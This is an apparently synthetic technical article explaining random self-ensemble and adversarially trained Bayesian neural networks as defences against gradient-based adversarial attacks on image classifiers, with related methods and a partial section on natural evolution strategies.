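# Random self-ensembles and adversarially trained Bayesian neural networks as defences against gradient attacks

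## Gradient attacks and networks with random weights

Random self-ensemble (RSE), first published in 2017, and Adv-BNN, first published in 2018, defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies them. Both defences replace one fixed neural network with a distribution of networks. RSE adds Gaussian noise inside the network, while Adv-BNN gives each weight its own probability distribution and trains on adversarial examples.

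Researchers have known about adversarial examples in deep networks for more than a decade. An attacker can alter a photograph of a horse so slightly that a person barely notices, and a network that labelled the original correctly may then label it a ship. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

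### The threat model

An image classifier is a function $f(x; w)$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each possible class. The weights $w$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss $\ell(f(x;w), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\xi$ to the original image $x_o$ and succeeds if some wrong class now has the highest probability while

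$$\|\xi\|_\infty \le \gamma .$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\gamma$ is the attack radius. Most of the experiments on these defences use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual radius there is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values may move by about 3% of its range. Much of the literature writes $\varepsilon$ for this radius, but *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Adv-BNN, uses $\gamma$ and leaves $\varepsilon$ free for random noise.

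The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the radius. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can typically only submit inputs and read the outputs, from white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's internals. If the network is randomised, the white-box attacker is assumed to know the architecture, the weights or their distribution, and how the defence works. The only thing hidden from this attacker is which random draws the network will make when it classifies the attacked image.

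Researchers compare defences by their robust accuracy, which Salvatore and colleagues define strictly as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the radius succeeds. Testing every perturbation is infeasible because a single CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ neighbours within a radius of 8/255 if pixel values move in steps of 1/255. Testers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. This count is an upper bound on the true figure, since an undiscovered attack may succeed on more images. The measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so two figures are comparable only if the same attack produced both.

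### Attacks that follow the gradient

Networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each colour value of each pixel. These rates of change form the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

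$$x^{\text{adv}} = x_o + \gamma \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_o; w), y)\big).$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the loss is roughly linear close to $x_o$. A perturbation $\xi$ therefore raises the loss by about the sum of each pixel value's change times its gradient entry. If no change can exceed $\gamma$ in size, the attacker raises the loss most by changing every value by the full $\gamma$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. Each change raises the loss very little, but the effects of all 3,072 changes add up.

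The linear picture gets worse with distance from the original image, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\gamma\Big\{x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t; w), y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\gamma$ is the projection, which clips any pixel more than $\gamma$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed region. Despite the name projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss, by descending on its negative. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a random point inside the region and take ten steps of 2/255 to generate attacks for training, and forty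 steps for testing. Even a long run can stop at a local maximum, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may not find the worst image within the radius.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, published in 2017, has no fixed radius. It searches for a perturbation that is small and also successful, by minimising

$$\|\xi\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x_o + \xi),$$

where the norm is now the ordinary Euclidean length, and $h$ is a function of the network's outputs that stays positive as long as the correct class leads. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. With a small $c$ the solver keeps the image close to the original and often fails to fool the network; with a large $c$ it fools the network more reliably at the price of more visible distortion. An attacker normally tries several values and keeps the smallest distortion that works. For a tester this makes the attack less convenient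 than PGD, and Liu and colleagues give that as an advantage of PGD: the tester sets $\gamma$ directly, whereas in the Carlini-Wagner attack the distortion responds only indirectly to the constant.

Most recent evaluations use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020 with fixed settings so that testers could not weaken it by careless tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and use different losses, one attack that searches for the nearest boundary between classes, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works by trial and error on the model's outputs.

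### Adversarial training and the current yardstick

The most direct defence is to put the attack into the training loop. Madry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \gamma} \ell(f(x+\xi; w), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attacker finds. At each training step, PGD turns a batch of images into adversarial examples against the current network, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those examples. The attacks therefore change as the network does. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

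According to Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, after nearly ten years of work on defences, only adversarial training had produced empirical robustness results that held up against later attacks at the usual radii. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count it among the most effective approaches and build on it.

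As of April 2026, the best network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at a radius of 8/255, which is the figure to compare with any rival defence at that radius. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network adversarially, using 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard gives 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' original model and 0.0% for a network with standard training, which classifies 94.78% of unattacked images correctly. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% from their own AutoAttack evaluation, but their network is not on the leaderboard.

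Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images probably cannot reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study with human volunteers and estimated that people, too, reach only about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label.

RSE and Adv-BNN are not eligible for this ranking. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at prediction time because attacks designed for the particular defence often break them, and because testing them fairly takes more care and computation. Comparing a randomised defence with the yardstick therefore requires results from separate experiments.

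### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a probability distribution over all settings. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, which expresses what weights are plausible before any data arrive; Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on zero. The training data $D$ then turn the prior into a posterior by Bayes' theorem:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'} .$$

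Weights that explain the data well gain probability and the rest lose it. To classify a new image, the BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice it draws $n$ samples $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and computes

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, w_k).$$

The posterior is hard to compute because the denominator of Bayes' theorem is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. It has one dimension for each weight, and the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 have between 6 million and 316 million weights. The integral also has no closed form, because the network's output is a non-linear function of its weights. Every practical BNN therefore approximates the posterior, and the approximations differ a good deal in quality.

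Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to sampling from the true posterior. It simulates a particle moving through the space of weights so that, after a long enough run, the points it visits are samples from that posterior. Feng and colleagues report that specialists regard HMC as the gold standard, but that in practice it can handle only a few hundred thousand weights, far fewer than even the smallest of those CIFAR-10 networks has.

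Variational inference trades exactness for speed. It approximates the posterior with a member of a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, chosen to be closest to the posterior in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The usual family is the factorised Gaussian, in which the weights are independent and each has its own mean and variance. Liu and colleagues, who use this family for Adv-BNN, concede that its main weakness is that it cannot represent correlations between weights, which appear to be high within each filter of an image network.

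Since the posterior is unknown, nobody can compute the distance to it directly. Variational inference instead maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO),

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big),$$

which rewards weights that fit the data and penalises a $q$ that strays far from the prior. The bound falls short of $\log p(D)$ by exactly the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so raising the one lowers the other.

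Monte Carlo dropout is a variational method that requires less computation. Dropout, originally used to prevent overfitting, switches off random units in a network during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and averages the outputs of several passes.

### Why randomness might help

One of two reasons for putting random draws into a classifier is that they disturb the attacker's gradient. A PGD attacker who computes each step on a fresh draw of the weights follows a direction that changes from step to step, and the network then classifies the finished image with yet another draw. Liu and colleagues describe a line of defences, including RSE, as adding random components to hide gradient information. They note that this also hinders black-box attackers, who estimate gradients by comparing the outputs for two nearly identical images. Noise obscures the small difference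 between the outputs, so the attacker needs many more queries.

The other reason is that an average over many networks may be a better classifier. A perturbation tailored to one network may not affect the others, so an attacker must find a single perturbation that works on most of the draws at once. Random weights also remove the need to store each network separately, since any number can be drawn from one stored distribution. For BNNs in particular, Feng and colleagues grant that the idea is plausible in principle. A posterior contains information about what the training data left uncertain, and a model with that information might recognise an adversarial example as unfamiliar.

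The value of a defence depends on which of these reasons explains its results. If the noise only disturbs the gradient, the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who averages the gradient over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) may find them. If averaging predictions has improved the classifier itself, fewer adversarial examples exist within the radius, so even a stronger attack has fewer to find.

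Robust accuracy alone cannot show that a defence works, because a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. A successful attack proves that the network misclassifies an adversarial version of that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the radius or that the search was too weak to find one. The second case is common, and defences whose gradients are too noisy or too close to zero to guide an attack are said to have obfuscated gradients. Feng and colleagues note that many published defences failed once someone implemented a known attack more carefully or adapted it to the defence.

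RobustBench records several such drops in robust accuracy, all in networks with no randomness at prediction. A 2020 defence called k-winners-take-all kept 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% when testers added repeated runs of Square Attack. A separate evaluation, designed for the defence but run on a different network, left 0.16%. MeanSparse, a much stronger entry, would lead the table if it were ranked by its 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. It ranks second because a version of PGD adapted to its unusual internal operation reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

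According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist advises testers to design attacks for the specific defence, use several kinds of attack and verify that each has converged. Wang was similarly cautious in testing his own defence. Because it contains a discontinuous step that stalls gradient attacks, he also tested it with attacks generated on substitute networks without that step.

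## How random self-ensemble and Adv-BNN are built

RSE and Adv-BNN each store one set of parameters and add random noise on every forward pass (a single run of an image through the network), so each pass uses a slightly different network. RSE adds the noise to the signals passed between layers, and Adv-BNN adds it to the weights.

### The noise layers of RSE

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, wanted to average the predictions of many networks without having to store them all. AlexNet, an early image classifier, takes up 240 megabytes, so a hundred networks of that size need 24 gigabytes. It is also hard to find many networks that differ from one another but are about equally accurate. Random self-ensemble (RSE) avoids both problems by drawing all the members of the ensemble from one network.

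RSE adds a noise layer before every convolution layer in an image classifier. A convolution layer slides small filters across the image or the output of an earlier layer. The noise layer takes an input $z$ and outputs $z + \epsilon$, where each entry of $\epsilon$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

The first noise layer acts on the pixels, which are scaled from 0 to 1, and has $\sigma = 0.2$, while the deeper noise layers have $\sigma = 0.1$. Liu and colleagues used these values for VGG-16, a standard network for CIFAR-10, and for a smaller network on STL-10, a dataset of larger images. For a third network, ResNeXt, they set both values to 0.1. They chose the levels by hand after trying four settings on VGG-16, and found that more noise reduced accuracy somewhat when the attack was weak. A $\sigma$ of 0.2 is more than six times the usual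 attack radius of 8/255, so RSE changes a typical pixel much more than the attacker is allowed to, though in a random direction.

The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Liu and colleagues mention a version in which a random switch turns each entry of the noise on or off. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the type of noise made no difference to the robustness of a similar network.

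Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a training image $x_i$ with its label $y_i$.
2. Draw fresh noise for every noise layer.
3. Run the image through the noisy network $f_\epsilon$ and backpropagate to obtain the gradient $\nabla_w\, \ell(f_\epsilon(x_i; w), y_i)$.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.

No attack appears in this loop. Since the noise is new at every step, the weights cannot adapt to any particular draw, and over many steps the procedure minimises the expected loss

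$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\ell\big(f_\epsilon(x_i; w), y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of training images.

To classify a new image, RSE runs it through the network $n$ times with fresh noise each time, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest total. Liu and colleagues used 50 runs, but accuracy on unattacked images levelled off after about ten. With weaker noise it levelled off sooner, and averaging helped less.

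### Why training on single draws suits an averaged prediction

RSE trains one noisy network at a time but predicts with the average of many. Jensen's inequality connects the two. If a function $\varphi$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average: $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)] \ge \varphi(\mathbb{E}[X])$. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, which is a convex function of $p$. Write $p_\epsilon$ for the probability that the network with noise $\epsilon$ gives to the correct class. Then

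$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[-\log p_\epsilon\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[p_\epsilon\big].$$

The left side is RSE's training loss on the image, and the right side is the loss of the averaged prediction. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose two equally likely draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their average loss is about 1.20, but the averaged probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. The two sides are equal when all draws agree, so the training loss includes an extra penalty for disagreement between draws.

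The inequality also gives a simple guarantee for individual images. If the expected training loss on an image is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the averaged prediction gives the correct class more than half of the total probability, and no other class can win. (With only ten draws this holds approximately, since ten draws only estimate the average.)

Liu and colleagues then extend the argument to the predicted class $\hat{y}$. This class has the highest averaged probability by definition, so substituting it for the correct class on the right-hand side cannot make that side larger. The training loss is therefore also an upper bound on $-\log$ of the network's confidence in its own prediction. This adds little, because a network can be confident and wrong. Applying the result to new images also requires the usual assumption that the network performs about as well on them as on the training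 images.

The derivation concerns unattacked images, so it explains how RSE can stay accurate despite heavy noise but gives no reason to expect robustness. Liu and colleagues base their case for robustness on a separate claim, that training with noise penalises how fast the loss can change with the input.

### Removing the noise from training or from prediction

The inequality is useful only if training has made the noisy loss small. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by taking a VGG-16 network with ordinary training and adding noise layers only at prediction. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from about 92% to about 20% (random guessing gives 10%), even though they averaged predictions over many noise draws.

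They also tried the reverse, with noise during training and a single noise-free pass at prediction. This network's accuracy fell under weaker attacks than full RSE's did, so they concluded that averaging noisy predictions helps in a way that noisy training alone does not. The comparison does not show whether averaging noisy predictions produces a better classifier or a gradient that is harder for the attacker to follow, because removing the noise at prediction removes both possible benefits.

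*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar collapse at a much lower noise level. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at test time reduced a network to random guessing, and only training with noise restored its accuracy. Raising the standard deviation to 0.07 improved robustness further but lowered accuracy on clean images.

### A distribution for every weight in Adv-BNN

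A year after RSE, two members of its team, Xuanqing Liu and Cho-Jui Hsieh, returned with other co-authors and a criticism of their own method. Liu and colleagues argued that adding noise blindly to every layer is not the best way to use randomness, and that the user of RSE has to set the noise level in advance. Adv-BNN puts the noise in the weights and learns its size:

$$w_i = \mu_i + \exp(s_i)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

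Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of weight $i$ and $\exp(s_i)$ is its standard deviation. The optimiser can give $s_i$ any real value, and the standard deviation will stay positive. The product of the weights' distributions is the factorised Gaussian $q(w)$ used in variational inference. The prior $p(w)$ gives every weight mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma_0$, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for their other datasets.

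An ordinary Bayesian neural network would now maximise the evidence lower bound. Adv-BNN maximises a version with an attacker inside it:

$$\max_{\mu, s}\;\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\xi_i\|_\infty \le \gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \xi_i, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\right\}.$$

The minimum is the only new part of the formula. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the correct label least probable, which is the same as maximising the cross-entropy, so the formula combines Madry and colleagues' min-max problem with variational inference. The worst image in the allowed region cannot give the correct label a higher probability than the original image does, so the new objective is never larger than the ordinary evidence lower bound and is itself a looser lower bound on $\log p(D)$.

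The minimum is outside the expectation, so the attacker must choose one perturbation that works on average over the distribution of networks. This fits the white-box threat model, in which the attacker cannot see which network is drawn. An attacker who could see each draw would choose a separate perturbation for each one and do more damage.

Jensen's inequality also applies here, and gives a stronger result than it does for RSE. At every perturbed image, the expected loss over draws is at least the loss of the averaged prediction, so the worst expected loss is at least the worst loss of the averaged classifier. If training solved the attacker's problem exactly, a small training loss would guarantee that the averaged classifier is robust on the training images. The guarantee fails wherever PGD doesn't find the worst perturbed image.

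### The penalty that keeps the noise alive

For a Gaussian prior and independent Gaussian weights, the KL term has an exact formula. Each weight contributes

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\exp(s_i)} + \frac{\exp(2s_i) + \mu_i^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

and the total is the sum over all weights. Liu and colleagues considered more flexible priors, such as mixtures of Gaussians, but the KL term would then need estimation by sampling, which is noisier and slows training.

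Dividing by the number of training images and changing the sign gives the loss that the optimiser minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mu, s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{adv}}, w) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}_j, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of the KL term, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the weight that variational inference prescribes. It is unrelated to PGD's step size, which is usually written with the same letter. Liu and colleagues found that the prescribed weight could be too strong for a small dataset or a large network. They kept $\alpha = 1$ for CIFAR-10 but used 1/50 for STL-10 and for ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet. They also suggest reducing $\alpha$ when Adv-BNN loses too much accuracy on unattacked images.

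These changes make Adv-BNN less strictly Bayesian. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. Even when $\alpha = 1$, $q$ no longer approximates the posterior for the original data, because the network is trained on attacked images. Adv-BNN keeps the form and penalty of a Bayesian network, but its weight distribution does not represent the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

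The derivatives of the KL term show what the penalty does to each weight:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}_i}{\partial \mu_i} = \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\exp(2s_i)}{\sigma_0^2} - 1.$$

The first pulls the mean towards zero, like ordinary weight decay. The second is negative whenever the standard deviation is below $\sigma_0$, so gradient descent then increases the noise. Without it, the classification loss would tend to shrink the noise to zero, because random changes to the weights usually make the training images harder to classify. RSE doesn't have this problem because its noise levels are fixed.

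### Gradients through a random draw

The classification part of the loss depends on random weights whose distribution the optimiser is trying to change, and no formula gives its average over all draws. Liu and colleagues use a method called Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues published in 2015. Because $w_i = \mu_i + \exp(s_i)\,\epsilon_i$, all the randomness sits in $\epsilon_i$, which has no parameters, and ordinary backpropagation can pass through the rest. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the classification loss with respect to the sampled weight $w_i$. By the chain rule,

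$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu_i}\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[g_i], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[g_i \exp(s_i)\,\epsilon_i\big].$$

A single draw gives an unbiased estimate of both. The second expression determines how the noise is distributed across the weights. Suppose the loss rises whenever a weight moves away from its mean in either direction. Then $g_i$ has the same sign as $\epsilon_i$, so their product is positive on average and gradient descent reduces the noise in that weight. If a weight hardly affects the loss, the product is near zero, and the KL term moves the weight's noise back towards $\sigma_0$.

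With the KL term included, one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the two parameters of a weight as follows:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta\left[g_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_0^2}\right],$$

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \eta\left[g_i \exp(s_i)\,\epsilon_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left(\frac{\exp(2s_i)}{\sigma_0^2} - 1\right)\right].$$

A full training iteration then runs like this:

1. **Attack.** Take a batch of images and run ten steps of PGD against the current network, with a new draw of the weights at each step. For CIFAR-10 the radius is 8/256, marginally smaller than the usual 8/255.
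2. **Sample.** Keep the attacked images fixed and draw a new set of weights.
3. **Forward pass.** Run the attacked images through the sampled network, compute the cross-entropy and add the KL term from its formula.
4. **Update.** Backpropagate once and adjust every $\mu_i$ and $s_i$.

The attack in the first step uses one gradient for each update to the image, rather than an average of several. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging happens over the course of the attack, because the noise in successive updates tends to cancel out. Ten updates use ten random draws, each at a slightly different image.

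### What the two defences cost

Adv-BNN stores two numbers for each weight, so a ResNet-18 network with 11.2 million parameters would need about 22.3 million. The programmer can build an Adv-BNN fairly simply by replacing the convolution, batch-normalisation and linear layers with versions that sample their weights. Liu and colleagues report that training takes little longer than ordinary adversarial training, which is plausible because the ten attack steps account for most of the computation in both.

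RSE adds no parameters and does not require generating adversarial examples during training. Liu and colleagues estimated in 2017 that adversarial training with PGD took about ten times as long as RSE.

Both defences run the network repeatedly for each prediction. For Adv-BNN, 10 to 20 forward passes were enough in a test on ImageNet-143, and the number did not seem to depend on the strength of the attack. Classifying an image therefore takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as it would with a single network of the same size.

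### Noise in the signals and noise in the weights

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $\sum_j w_j z_j$. RSE changes the inputs, so the sum becomes

$$\sum_j w_j (z_j + \epsilon_j) = \sum_j w_j z_j + \sum_j w_j \epsilon_j .$$

The added noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, which is the same for every image. In Adv-BNN the sum is

$$\sum_j \big(\mu_j + \exp(s_j)\,\epsilon_j\big) z_j = \sum_j \mu_j z_j + \sum_j \exp(s_j)\,\epsilon_j z_j ,$$

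and its noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum_j \exp(2s_j)\, z_j^2}$. A strong signal brings more noise with it, and an input of zero brings none. The noise also has a different pattern across the image. RSE draws it separately for every position, whereas a convolution filter in Adv-BNN is drawn once and then slides over the whole image, so the same random change applies everywhere.

RSE uses two hand-picked noise levels, while Adv-BNN learns one for each weight. In RSE's inner layers, training can in principle make the signals so large that the fixed noise of 0.1 hardly matters. It cannot do this at the input, where the pixel scale is given.

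Adversarial training is the difference between the two methods that matters most when interpreting their results. RSE is trained only on ordinary images with random noise, so any robustness it has must come from the noise. Adv-BNN combines noise with adversarial training, which already works as a defence on its own. To find out what the random weights add, one has to compare Adv-BNN with an adversarially trained network that has fixed weights, using an attack that is equally strong against both.

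### How later designs changed the recipe

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, known as PNI, looked for a middle way between RSE's two fixed levels and Adv-BNN's millions of learned ones. (The version published in 2019 lists He first.) PNI adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the spread of the values it disturbs,

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + a\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_v^2),$$

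where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of all the values in the layer and $a$ is a learned coefficient. Tying the noise to $\sigma_v$ means that training cannot escape it by making the values larger. By default $v$ stands for the weights, and each layer has a single coefficient. A ResNet-20 network, which has about 270,000 parameters, therefore needs only 20 more. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) also evaluates versions with a separate coefficient for each channel or each element.

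PNI has no KL term, so training can shrink its noise to almost nothing. Rakin and colleagues started all 20 noise coefficients at 0.25, and after ordinary training all were below 0.01. They then trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, with the noise active while PGD generated the attacks. A few early layers kept substantial noise, with one coefficient at 0.771, but 12 of the 20 still ended below 0.01. When they turned the noise off during attack generation, one coefficient rose to 5.856 and accuracy on clean images fell to 71%, compared with about 85% when the noise was on. They suspected that the gradients had become unstable.

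Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) designed *Learn2Perturb* to stop this decay. It adds noise after each convolution, with a separate learned standard deviation $\theta$ for every element of the layer's output. Training runs for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without noise, then alternates between updating the weights with the noise levels fixed and updating the noise levels with the weights fixed. The loss includes a term proportional to $-\sqrt{\theta}/\tau$, which rewards larger noise. This term pushes $\theta$ up most strongly when $\theta$ is small, and its effect weakens over time because $\tau$ is a harmonic sum ($1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$) that grows with each epoch. A fixed minimum prevents any noise level from reaching zero. The reward has the same function as the KL term in Adv-BNN, but there is no prior to set how much noise is enough. Like PNI and Adv-BNN,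 Learn2Perturb trains on PGD examples.

Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, kept the Bayesian weights and dropped the attack from the training loop. They wanted the network to depend on many pixels a little and on no pixel very much. For each image they draw the random weights $K = 10$ times, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels for each draw, and scale it to length one. Call the result $u$. One penalty,

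$$\Omega_M = \sum_d \big(\mathbb{E}[u_d]\big)^2 ,$$

where $d$ runs over the pixel values, is small when the gradients of different draws point in different directions. A second penalty discourages gradients that concentrate on a few pixels, and a third pushes every pixel value towards the same variance across draws. Ten draws for every batch are expensive, so Bender and colleagues make only about the last quarter of the network random and run the rest once. An optional extra adds adversarial examples computed in advance from an ordinary network, which is much cheaper than generating new ones at every step.

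The first penalty could help for either of the two reasons for using randomness. It may only disturb the attacker's gradient, but if the gradients of different draws also cancel out on average, the averaged classifier itself is less sensitive around that image. Bender and colleagues suspected that their networks for handwritten digits had both real robustness and obfuscated gradients.

Doan and colleagues added another Bayesian defence in 2022, with a training method based on information gain. The title of their paper, *Bayesian learning with information gain provably bounds risk for a robust adversarial defense*, claims a proof, which would be stronger support than the experiments behind the earlier designs.

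More recent work has changed two assumptions of RSE and Adv-BNN, the worst-case attacker and the unstructured noise. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) replaces Adv-BNN's single worst image with a probability distribution over attacks. It assumes that each training label came from an unobserved corrupted image, and averages over the possible corruptions. This gives a "robust posterior" over the weights, which is again approximated by variational inference. Prediction takes no more computation than with an ordinary Bayesian network. In the paper's experiments, this training could also protect against types of attack not used in training.

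RSE adds noise that is equally strong in every direction. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) instead measures how a layer's signals differ between clean and modified images, then adds noise with the same covariance as those differences, so that it is strongest in the directions that modifications move the signals. This structured noise gave better robustness than unstructured noise across many attacks, though the benefit depended on the noise's strength and the layer it was added to. Noise derived from one adversarial attack also worked well against others, but noise derived from natural changes to an image mostly helped only against the same kind of change.

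## What these defences share with natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) optimise functions whose gradients can't be computed. They date from 2008, before research on adversarial examples in deep networks began, but like RSE and Adv-BNN they optimise an average over randomly perturbed candidates rather than the result for a single one. If optimising such an average were enough to make a network robust, networks trained by evolution strategies should also resist attacks.

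### How NES works

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, start from problems such as aircraft design, where an engineer can score a candidate solution $z$ but has no formula for how the score $f(z)$ depends on it. NES does not improve one candidate directly. It keeps a probability distribution over candidates, the search distribution $\pi(z \mid \theta)$, and adjusts the distribution's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected score

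$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[f(z)] = \int f(z)\, \pi(z \mid \theta)\, dz .$$

If the search distribution is a Gaussian, $\theta$ consists of its mean and covariance. The parameters appear only in the density $\pi$, which has a known formula, so there is no need to differentiate $f$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi$, the gradient is itself an average over samples:

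$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[f(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} f(z_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z_k \mid \theta).$$

This is the score-function gradient, named after the statistical term for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, which is unrelated to the score $f$. For a single variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\mu$ is $(z-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which points from the mean towards the sample. Each sample therefore pulls the mean towards itself in proportion to its score $f$.

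Following this gradient directly works badly. A sample can be written as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. It then contributes $f(z)\,\epsilon/\sigma$ to the gradient for the mean and $f(z)(\epsilon^2-1)/\sigma$ to the gradient for the standard deviation. The search can only locate an optimum precisely if $\sigma$ shrinks, but both terms grow as it does, so the steps become large and erratic when they need to be small. When Wierstra and colleagues tested this on the simple task of minimising $z^2$, the search failed to settle on the minimum even with a small learning rate and ten samples per step.

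Their remedy is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. Moving the mean by 0.1 barely affects a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but if the standard deviation is 0.01, the old and new distributions hardly overlap. NES therefore looks for the best step among those that change the distribution by the same small KL divergence. For a small step $\delta$ this divergence is $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta$, where

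$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi^\top\big]$$

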